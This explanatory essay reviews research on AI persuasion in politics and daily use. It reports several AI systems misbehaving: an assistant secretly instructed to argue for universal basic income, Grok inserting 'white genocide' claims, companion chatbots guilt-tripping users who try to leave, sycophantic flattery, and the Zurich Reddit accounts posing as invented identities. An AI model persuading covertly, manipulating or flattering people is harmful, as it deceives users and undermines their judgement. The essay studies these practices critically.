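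Participants in the US experiment also had a reason to trust the chatbot, because the researchers told them it was neutral and revealed its instructions only at the end. (Nature Asia's 2025 summary of the study reports instead that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.) A campaign that openly runs its own chatbot can't present it as neutral, and earlier experiments found that people are harder to persuade when they think a model is biased.

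In the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Rand, 2025), one referee made the more basic objection that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments, and that nobody checked whether they went on to vote differently.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Researchers need to compare chatbots with existing campaign methods to find out whether they give campaigns anything new. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) first compared a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a three-minute video of a teacher who supported lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. The two were equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later. A second experiment compared the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of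 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The chatbot had no advantage, and the advertisements did slightly better on the full five-point scale.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with stronger models and 19,145 participants. Its main measure was the share of people who supported the position, so the effects are in percentage points and can't be compared directly with average shifts on a 100-point scale. On college fees for undocumented immigrants, four models raised support by an average of 20.3 points, and an advertisement raised it by 13.5.

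The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker. A technical fault left the advertisement blank, so the researchers used the 9.7-point effect measured in the 2025 study. They reweighted that figure to match the new participants, which lowered it to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. That is a large correction, given that the two groups of participants differed only slightly on the traits the researchers adjusted for. Without it, the chatbots' lead would be 3.9 points instead of 7.7.

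The second half of the study tested newer models, with no advertisement for comparison. Each chatbot argued against whatever the participant believed.

| Model | Rise in support for the chatbot's position (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 |

The instruction to present facts and evidence, which had worked best in the 77,000-person experiment, gave no overall advantage here. With it, Claude's effect rose from 17.4 points to 20.3, but GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0. When GPT-5 chose its own approach, it often urged people to do something, such as call their state representative, and opinions changed more in conversations with more of these appeals. The appeals may not have caused the larger changes, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative once the person has started to agree with it.

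These models were more persuasive than an advertisement once people were looking at one or the other. But the median conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, while the advertisement was over in a minute and required no participation.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues built their 2025 framework around that difference. A campaign first has to get a voter's attention and then has to change the voter's mind, so

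cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ effect per person reached

For advertisements, the researchers assumed a price of $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents per view. Their survey experiment had found a lasting effect of about 5 percentage points, but participants had to watch the video and pay attention. The researchers therefore asked 12 experts how much of a survey effect would survive in an ordinary YouTube advertisement. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. They used the lowest answer, which gives $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01), or $100 per persuaded voter.

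To estimate the cost of persuasion by chatbot, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to one. They spent $199.74 to get 55 conversations without paying participants, and $264.35 to get 102 when they offered $1 each. Including about 5 cents of computing, a conversation cost $3.68 without the payment and $2.64 with it. They assumed these conversations would keep the full 5-point effect, which put the cost per persuaded voter at $74 and $53 respectively. Recruiting through the survey site Prolific lowered it to $48.

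The chatbot's advantage depends on treating the two methods so differently. Under these assumptions, an advertisement costs $1 divided by the share of its effect that survives, so it costs less than the paid chatbot if more than about 2% survives. About eleven of the experts may well have expected that. The table shows how the figures for the paid Meta offer change under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Advertisement | Chatbot |
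|---|---|---|
| Advertisement keeps 1% of its effect, chatbot keeps all | $100 | $53 |
| Advertisement keeps 14%, chatbot keeps all | $7 | $53 |
| Both keep 14% | $7 | $377 |
| As in the first row, but a tenth as many people agree to talk | $100 | $223 |

The third row probably understates chatbots' effectiveness, since anyone typing replies must be paying some attention. But the first row overstates it. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that the people recruited on Meta were less persuadable or less engaged than the survey participants who produced the 5-point figure.

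The last row follows from splitting the cost of a conversation into two parts. If a is the price of showing one person the invitation, r is the share who start talking, p is the payment and computing for each conversation, and e is the effect, then

cost per persuaded voter = (a / r + p) / e

The paid offer reached 8,253 people for $96.35, or 1.2 cents each. It led to 102 conversations, a rate of 1.2%, so recruitment cost 94 cents per conversation. The payment and computing added $1.70. If only 0.12% had agreed to talk, recruitment would have cost $9.45 per conversation, and each persuaded voter would have cost $223. When fewer than about 0.35% of people accept the offer, the chatbot costs more per persuaded voter than even the $100 advertisement.

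Low take-up also limits the number of votes, whatever the budget. Only 73 of the 8,253 people sent the chatbot two or more messages. If half of American adults saw the same offer and responded at the same rate, about 1.1 million would have a conversation that long, and a 5-point effect would yield about 57,000 votes nationwide. With a tenth of the take-up, it would yield under 6,000. If the newest models are 50% more persuasive, the cost falls from $53 to $35, which is still five times the cost of an advertisement that keeps 14% of its effect.

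### Text messages in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 midterms, some US campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters. Usually a person wrote and sent the first message, and the AI took over if the voter answered, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* One supplier, Convos, had worked with 10 campaigns the year before and was aiming for more than 100. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI" in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

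The best-documented case is a Wisconsin Supreme Court race in which the group Defend Our Courts used a Convos chatbot to text undecided voters in support of Chris Taylor. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received messages and over 10,000 responded. The response rate was therefore about 0.9%. If every response had led to a proper conversation with a 5-point effect, the campaign would have gained around 500 votes, but some of the responses were presumably requests to stop.

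Suppliers give higher figures. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. The response rate counts people and the 1% counts messages, so both can be true if most people got several texts. Campaigns pay for messages. If each message costs three cents and a conversation has the 5-point effect, the formula above gives a cost per persuaded voter of about $61 if 1% of messages start a conversation, and $7 if 10% do.

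Campaigns used the chatbots both to try to persuade voters and to record what they cared about, which a campaign can use in its other messages. Santalucia described this as "listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before". A campaign that mainly wants to know what worries people in Milwaukee may be happy with 10,000 replies, even if hardly anyone changes their mind.

### Can election results show whether AI persuaded anyone?

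Two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued that the persuasive power found in experiments had not appeared in the real world. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, who lost badly. He reasoned that if AI messages had changed minds, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

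We can learn almost nothing about conversations from the spending figure, because viewers can't argue with a video, even one made with AI. Its effect depends on the same things as any other advertisement's, and there is no reason to expect cheaper footage to be as persuasive as a chatbot that answers objections. The loss doesn't show that the advertisements failed either, because the Republicans might have lost by more without them.

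Polling errors can't show whether the chatbots persuaded voters either, because the expected effect is too small. If 1% of voters had a conversation with a campaign's chatbot, and each conversation had a 5-point effect, the vote would shift by 0.05 percentage points. A four-point polling miss is 80 times as large, and misjudging who will turn out can cause one. Even if the effect were 20 points, about what the newest models achieve immediately after a chat, the shift would be only 0.2 points. An effect this small would be just as undetectable if the campaigns using chatbots had won. Any persuasion that happened before the last polls would also have shown up in them, so it wouldn't have caused a polling error.

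Democratic-aligned groups also used AI texting, and the polls underestimated Democrats. Treating that miss as proof that their chatbots worked very well would rely on the same reasoning and be equally worthless.

Tadepalli's argument about response rates is stronger. He cites a campaign whose chatbot got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and argues that experiments are an easy test because participants have already agreed to pay attention. This fits the Wisconsin figures and Chen and colleagues' results on Meta. His other main example, covert influence operations, mostly involves social media posts. The evidence supports his subtitle, that AIs "can't make you listen", but not the stronger conclusion that persuasion in studies fails to carry over to real life, because nobody has measured whether the people who did listen were persuaded.

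A campaign could measure it, but the obvious experiment would fail. Suppose it texted a random half of its list and compared the two halves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ in a yes-or-no outcome that about half of people choose, each group needs roughly

n = 3.92 / δ²

people. With 1% replying and a 5-point effect on those who reply, δ is 0.0005 and n is almost 16 million. It would be much better to wait until people reply, then randomly give some of them the persuasive chatbot and others a chat about something neutral. Now δ is 0.05, and about 1,600 people per group are enough. The Wisconsin campaign had three times that many replies, although it would still have needed many of those people to answer a survey afterwards.

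### Voters who start the conversation

Campaigns struggle to get voters to talk to a chatbot, but a growing number of voters ask one for advice on their own. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, reports that before the UK's local elections in May, nearly 5% of voters had already used a chatbot to help decide how to vote, and one in seven were open to it. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to use one before their 2025 parliamentary election. In these surveys, "using a chatbot to decide" could mean anything from checking a party's tax policy to following the chatbot's recommendation. Still, no campaign paid for these conversations, and 5% is several times the reply rate to campaign texts.

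Chatbots sometimes recommend a candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to help stop the Republican Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman advanced to the general election. Because the voter had asked for tactical advice, this isn't persuasion in the sense used in the experiments. But she was torn between two candidates, and a recommendation can easily decide such a voter's choice.

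Chatbots have also made mistakes about voting itself, as McQue reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common questions about registration, polling places and dates, even though accuracy was improving. Someone given the wrong deadline could miss the chance to vote, even if the chatbot didn't change their opinion.

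A well-designed chatbot can also help voters. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which the political scientist Semra Sevi and colleagues invited nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party ties to talk to a chatbot about where the parties stood on the issues they cared about most. The researchers report big effects on knowledge. Young voters without a party are less likely to vote than older ones, so they may have the most to gain from a patient explanation. They may also have the fewest fixed opinions, which would make them easier to sway with a slanted explanation.

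Campaigns have noticed that they can try to influence chatbots' answers without running their own chatbot. A study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* recommended that they publish clearer material on particular issues, because chatbots draw on party platforms and campaign websites. It also advised them to keep in mind that chatbots often cite old YouTube interviews. Companies do much the same to rank higher in search results. The answers could improve if candidates explain their policies properly as a result, but a voter who asks a supposedly neutral assistant may get a campaign's own wording without realising it.

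How much this could matter depends on whether the answers lean the same way. In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people intending to vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points. If 5% of voters consulted an assistant that argued for one candidate as effectively, the national result would move by about 0.1 points. A larger shift would require heavier use, more undecided users or repeated conversations. People already return to the same assistant day after day, mostly about things other than politics, and an eight-week field experiment tested the effect of an assistant arguing a little each time.

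## An everyday assistant that argued in passing for eight weeks

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. A question about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary led to a paragraph about the claim and about an anti-apartheid song, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. SpaceDaily described a similar reply to a question about HBO's name and reported that when a user asked why, Grok replied that its creators had instructed it to address the topic. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee, Newsday (2025) reported. The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. The next day, Grok called the claim "widely debunked" in a reply to Fortune (2025).

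One edit had changed what a chatbot wrote to a great many people, but it was so clumsy that they noticed at once. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler version in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an everyday assistant and secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views, but only when the subject fitted the conversation.

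### The assistant and its instruction

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Their assistant could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default, but participants could choose Claude Sonnet 5 instead, and they could import their preferences from the assistant they already used. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do small tasks with the assistant, such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

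The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups:

- The stealth group (1,422 people) used an assistant with the secret instruction for eight weeks.
- The control group (1,106) used the unmodified assistant.
- The overt group (632) also used the unmodified assistant, then had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that argued against their view.

Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

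The disputed issue was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to every person. Most Americans have no firm opinion about it, which should make them easier to persuade, and it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. An AI company might also want to promote it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that has studied UBI as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

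Under the instruction, the assistant could argue at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only if an opening arose. Someone asking how to budget after losing a job might get the usual advice plus a remark that a guaranteed monthly payment would make losing a job easier to manage. A second model checked whether each remark seemed natural, and the software cut closing paragraphs that looked forced.

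### What eight weeks achieved

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, the assistant had mentioned UBI to 60% of the stealth group. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken 11 more weeks. Even with these changes, UBI came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

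The table shows how far each method moved people towards the side that the chatbot argued, with 95% intervals where the paper gives them.

| Method | Attitude (standard deviations) | Attitude (five-point scale) | Position on $1,500 a month for every adult (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.05 | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 0.49 | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

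The stealth effect is barely statistically significant, and only because the researchers had registered a one-sided test, which detects movement only in the expected direction. The one-point shift on the payment question isn't significant by any test.

### Why rare exposure explains only part of the gap

If the secret instruction affected only the people who came across UBI, its effect on them was about

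0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057 standard deviations

which is still only a sixth of the overt effect. Velez and colleagues used a stricter definition of exposure that counts only conversations in which the assistant argued the side it was supposed to. The instruction raised the share of people with such a conversation by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 on those it reached. The interval runs from 0.000 to 0.136, so even the most generous estimate is under two-fifths of the overt effect.

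If everyone in the stealth group who came across UBI had moved as far as people did in the overt conversation, the group's average shift would have been 0.60 × 0.36, or about 0.22. The people who never came across UBI therefore account for the drop from 0.36 to 0.22, but not for the much steeper drop from 0.22 to 0.034.

The sentences that named UBI had a median total of 54 words in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. But people who came across UBI did so in three or four stealth conversations on average, so many of them probably read about 200 such words in total. The comparison is rough, because an overt conversation also contains plenty of argument that doesn't name UBI. Still, it suggests that 200 words persuade less as scattered asides than in one conversation where people can object and get an answer. Simon lists getting people's attention among the bottlenecks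 that limit AI persuasion. A person who wants help with a budget may give little attention to a remark about welfare policy, even while reading it.

Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the overt effect straight after the conversation, while a stealth remark could come weeks before the survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey. Among them, the estimated effect on people the argument reached was 0.14, about two-fifths of the overt effect. When the researchers widened the window to seven days, the estimate fell to 0.087. These respondents were not a random sample, and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from everyone else.

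A fairer test would compare how much of each effect remained after a month. If the overt effect here faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the 77,000-person experiment, to about 36% of its original size, it would fall to about 0.13. That is roughly twice the stealth effect on the people it reached, rather than five times. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey after four weeks but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, so we don't know how long either effect lasted.

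The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest openings, but they didn't seem to change their minds more. However, the whole group averaged about 1.2 such conversations and a shift of 0.034, so one extra conversation would add only about 0.03, too little to detect in groups of that size. The weekly surveys, which are a little more informative, showed no sign of the effect building up over the eight weeks.

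An earlier test on the same assistant suggests that secrecy wasn't the main obstacle. In July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. They had secretly instructed it to argue to half of the participants that social media is good for mental health, and to give the other half both sides. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced version, but the difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and close to zero after nine. This test wasn't preregistered, but it shows that an assistant with a hidden aim can persuade people quite well when they are already discussing the subject.

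### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments "likely overstate the persuasive risk" that AI poses to democracies. Multiplying a laboratory effect by the number of chatbot users does overstate the risk. But the laboratory measurement itself is not wrong, since a single overt conversation had a large effect on these participants too.

The same distinction is a problem for Linch, who rates current AI as a persuader between an ordinary person and a typical professional, largely because its effects in the world look small. In this study, everyday use had a small effect even though the models were very good at persuading people in a proper conversation. But Linch's definition of persuasion includes getting attention, and by that standard the lower rating is fair.

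Some features of the experiment probably made stealth persuasion easier than usual. The researchers chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, paid people to keep chatting and steered them towards economic topics. But participants had consented to a study in which they might see persuasive information, which could have made them more careful than ordinary users.

The instruction was also far more cautious than it had to be. A company could have its assistant wait until users raise a subject, then give them a full, slanted answer, much as the assistant did in the social media test. It could also have the assistant draw on sources that favor the company's position, or train the model to be persuasive. The experiment tested none of these methods on UBI, so it doesn't support the broader claim that a company would have to persuade people overtly to have a meaningful effect.

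The authors also argue that stealth persuasion drives users away. On five-point scales, people in the stealth group rated the assistant about 0.12 points more biased and 0.13 points more intent on persuading them, and were 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it. But they trusted it as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages. The weekly payment for ten conversations may have kept dissatisfied people from leaving, so the commercial cost could be anything from trivial to serious.

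Political conversations are a small share of all conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting and about 0.01% contained a request for a voting recommendation. Surveys that find nearly 5% of British voters using a chatbot to help them decide are consistent with this, because they count people rather than conversations. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 100 in the ten weeks before an election. If 0.51% of those are about the election, that is about one for every two users.

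Even a very small effect could change many people's minds. ChatGPT had a billion weekly users by 2026 (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*). If one in a hundred changed sides on a policy, that would be 10 million people. But the interval for the one-point shift runs from below zero to 3.7 points, so the number could be anywhere from zero to 37 million. The assistant in the experiment also argued against whatever view each participant held. A company promoting UBI could convert only people who didn't already support it, about 40% of the stealth group, which lowers the central estimate to 4 million. If all billion users voted, 4 million people switching sides could overturn a result only if the margin was under 0.8 percentage points. That is a small effect for a national campaign, but a company could produce it by adding a paragraph to its chatbot's instructions.

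### Persuasive techniques that nobody requested

Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could catch stealth persuasion, since it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. The auditors would need to know what to look for, because ordinary replies are already full of persuasive techniques. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and how things work. The models received minimal instructions in some conversations and were told to be persuasive in the rest. Another model then labelled the replies using a list of 40 techniques.

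With minimal instructions, 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same questions. Appeals to logic were the most common, appearing in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of people's. People appealed to negative emotion and gave personal testimony more often than the models did. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of the models' replies about mental health.

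These figures are less alarming than they sound. A good answer to why the sky is blue gives reasons, which the labelling model could count as an appeal to logic. Longer replies also have more room for at least one technique, and the researchers note that their simulated replies tended to be long. The audit measured only techniques, so it can't show whether the replies would have changed anyone's mind.

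An auditor can therefore learn almost nothing from the presence of persuasive techniques. They would learn more by sending a chatbot the same questions every week and checking whether its answers start to favour one side. UBI came up in only 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, so an auditor would also have to ask many questions about jobs and money to notice the change.

### Replies that keep people from leaving

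Stealth persuasion had little effect partly because the subject seldom came up. Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, have less of this problem because the relationship is the subject. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what such chatbots write when a user says goodbye.

They had GPT-4o play the user on six apps, exchange four messages with each chatbot and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. For instance, some made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others ignored the goodbye. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, the wellness companion Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so companies can avoid them.

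In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, chose a farewell message to send and got one of six replies. Those who got a plain goodbye sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed another 16 seconds. Those whose chatbot wrote that it wanted "to say one more thing" sent 3.6 more messages and stayed another 98 seconds. That is about 16 times as many messages, though the paper reports up to 14 times. Users sent 1.6 more messages even after a reply in which the chatbot pretended to grab their arm.

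People stayed out of curiosity or to complain, and there was no sign in their ratings that they stayed because they enjoyed it. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations. In three-quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, often politely. One participant reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

This is strong evidence that a chatbot's choice of words can lead people to act against their stated wishes. It is weaker evidence about attachment, because hardly anyone becomes attached to a chatbot in 15 minutes, and guilt didn't explain any of the results. People who have used a companion for a year might find it harder to leave, or might be quicker to ignore it. In a later experiment, the tactics also hurt the company by making people more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others.

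### Flattering assistants and people's judgement

General assistants can also persuade people by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a further experiment, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who talked to the flattering model were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends, than those who talked to the other.

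Conlon and Schwardmann reached a more reassuring conclusion in October 2026. In their experiment, 1,500 people made decisions on topics such as investments, sharing money and public policy. They first said which way they leaned, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The standard assistant was flattering, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet after talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided without AI. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that they would move further apart.

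Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering assistant with a less flattering one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary assistant with none. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their assistant more flattering, the two sides converged less, which fits Cheng and colleagues' result. An assistant can apparently flatter people and still tell them something useful, but they would learn more from one that flattered less. Quarrels may also be an especially bad case, because the assistant gets only one side of the story and has few facts to add.

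Flattery can also change whom people ask for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. Those who had a flattering AI became almost as inclined to turn to it for advice as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who had a neutral AI. They didn't spend less time with other people or become less humble about their own opinions. These effects are small, but the trial lasted only three weeks.

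Companies may not gain by adding more flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try flattering, neutral and challenging versions of an assistant, 54.6% preferred the flattering one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users gave an objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most flattering one 4.47. But they rated the standard assistant about as highly as the flattering versions, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-flattering assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. Users seem to dislike losing the flattery they are used to more than they want extra, which gives companies a reason to keep the existing flattery but little reason to add more.

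Flattery moves people towards what they already think, so it doesn't directly help a company that wants to change their views. It might help indirectly if people pay more attention to an assistant they like. Velez and colleagues found a stealth effect of 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their participants had used the assistant for only four weeks when it began to argue. None of these experiments tested an assistant that people had confided in for a year.

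## Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit and other platforms

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum of almost 4 million users where people publicly credit replies that changed their view. Unlike the participants in the eight-week experiment, the forum's users had not agreed to take part in a study and had no reason to think they were arguing with software.

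The credit is a delta (∆), which posters can award even for a small change of mind. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, includes a thread in which someone argued for paying teachers more in hard-to-staff subjects. One delta went to a reply about resentment between departments, and another to a reply proposing higher pay for all teachers.

### How the accounts worked

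The researchers' system handled each new post as follows:

1. A language model with web search filtered out posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023.
2. Software randomly assigned the post to one of three conditions.
3. In the personalised condition, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. Models wrote 16 replies, and another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament.
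5. After a delay, usually around 15 minutes, one of the accounts posted the winner.

In the generic condition, the models were given only the post. In the "community aligned" condition, the researchers generated replies with a version of GPT-4o they had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions the researchers gave the model for guessing users' personal details. They told it to look for clues such as slang, local sports teams and mentions of college. They also falsely told it that the users had given informed consent.

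| Source of the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Some of the accounts used invented identities. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) listed a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, so a person presumably approved the comments made under these identities.

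Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label the 1,532 AI comments that the moderators later released. The account claimed an invented identity, such as a profession or a background, in 42.9% of them. Jaidka and Ahmed also found disagreement in 93.3% of the comments, far more than in human ones, but the forum requires every direct reply to challenge the post. The human figures came from earlier studies of the forum rather than from the same threads.

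### Why 18% against 3% isn't a causal estimate

The researchers randomised posts between three kinds of AI, so their conclusion that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people does not rest on a randomised comparison. The human figure covers direct replies of every quality, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts and answered a post that had passed a filter. The generic version of the AI also did better than about 98% of individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. This comparison is fairer and suggests that the AI was good at earning deltas, but it isn't causal either, because those users chose which posts to answer.

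The analysis also leaves out more than half of the posts the accounts commented on. The researchers dropped posts that were later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 to 478. These posts were deleted after the AI had replied, so how the discussion went could have affected which ones were dropped. If none of the missing posts had produced a delta, the AI's overall success rate would fall from about 15% to under 7%. The human rate might fall too, but the researchers didn't report whether it excluded deleted posts.

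The comparisons among the AI conditions are more trustworthy, apart from the deletions. Personalisation added 1.2 percentage points, but if the groups were about the same size, the interval is roughly −7 to 10, so the experiment can't show whether profiling people helped. Fine-tuning on successful comments seems to have made the AI less persuasive, although that condition also used a different mix of models. In the 77,000-person experiment, imitating successful conversations hardly helped either.

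A delta is also public, and posters may sometimes award one out of politeness. Nobody measured the posters' beliefs before and after or asked them again a month later. A comment by a supposed abuse survivor may succeed because of the invented experience rather than the argument. The released archive doesn't identify which comment belonged to which condition, so outsiders can't separate the effects of the experience and the argument.

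The researchers also considered it a warning sign that no user had raised concerns about AI. But a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. The moderators listed 34 accounts, 13 of them as still active in April 2025.

### The responses

The researchers submitted their plans to a university ethics committee in April 2024. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. The researchers didn't tell the participants or the moderators about the study, and they broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. According to the moderators, they also switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones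 without consulting the committee again.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, asked it to prevent publication and informed the forum on 26 April. They objected to the deception and the profiling, and argued that publication would encourage others to experiment on the forum.

The university had formally warned the lead researcher, but it at first defended publication, saying that the risks were "minimal" and the insights important. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The university promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before experiments.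 Marketplace (2025) reported that Reddit was increasing its efforts to verify that users are human.

### Could the researchers have asked?

The researchers had a serious argument for secrecy. Paid participants know someone is observing them, and a propagandist wouldn't ask for consent. The posters had also invited others to try to change their views, so a counter-argument was hardly an unusual risk.

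In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler rejects the idea that deceiving a community without consent is low-risk. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, worries that the forum can't serve its purpose if members suspect each other of being bots. Such suspicion also harms people who never read an AI comment.

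An interview in the Swiss research magazine Horizons gives conditions for studying people without their consent. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be valuable enough to justify the study. Participants should also learn about the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. Even then, researchers need permission from whoever runs the community.

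Much of the dispute is about whether another method would have worked. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum. This method deceives nobody, but it can't show whether the original posters would have changed their minds. Other researchers at the same university came closer by studying live discussions. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) recruited 1,786 people for one experiment and 2,611 for another, and put them in small chat groups with a bot that suggested missing arguments. People raised more arguments when the bot acted as moderator, and labelling it as AI made no significant difference. However, the experiments measured the range of arguments and didn't test whether people changed their minds.

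Labels may matter more outside paid studies. For *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025), researchers ran an openly labelled AI account that commented on YouTube videos. YouTube removed many of its first comments, and one user replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and left. This is anecdotal, but it somewhat supports the Zurich team's claim that disclosure would have made their study unworkable.

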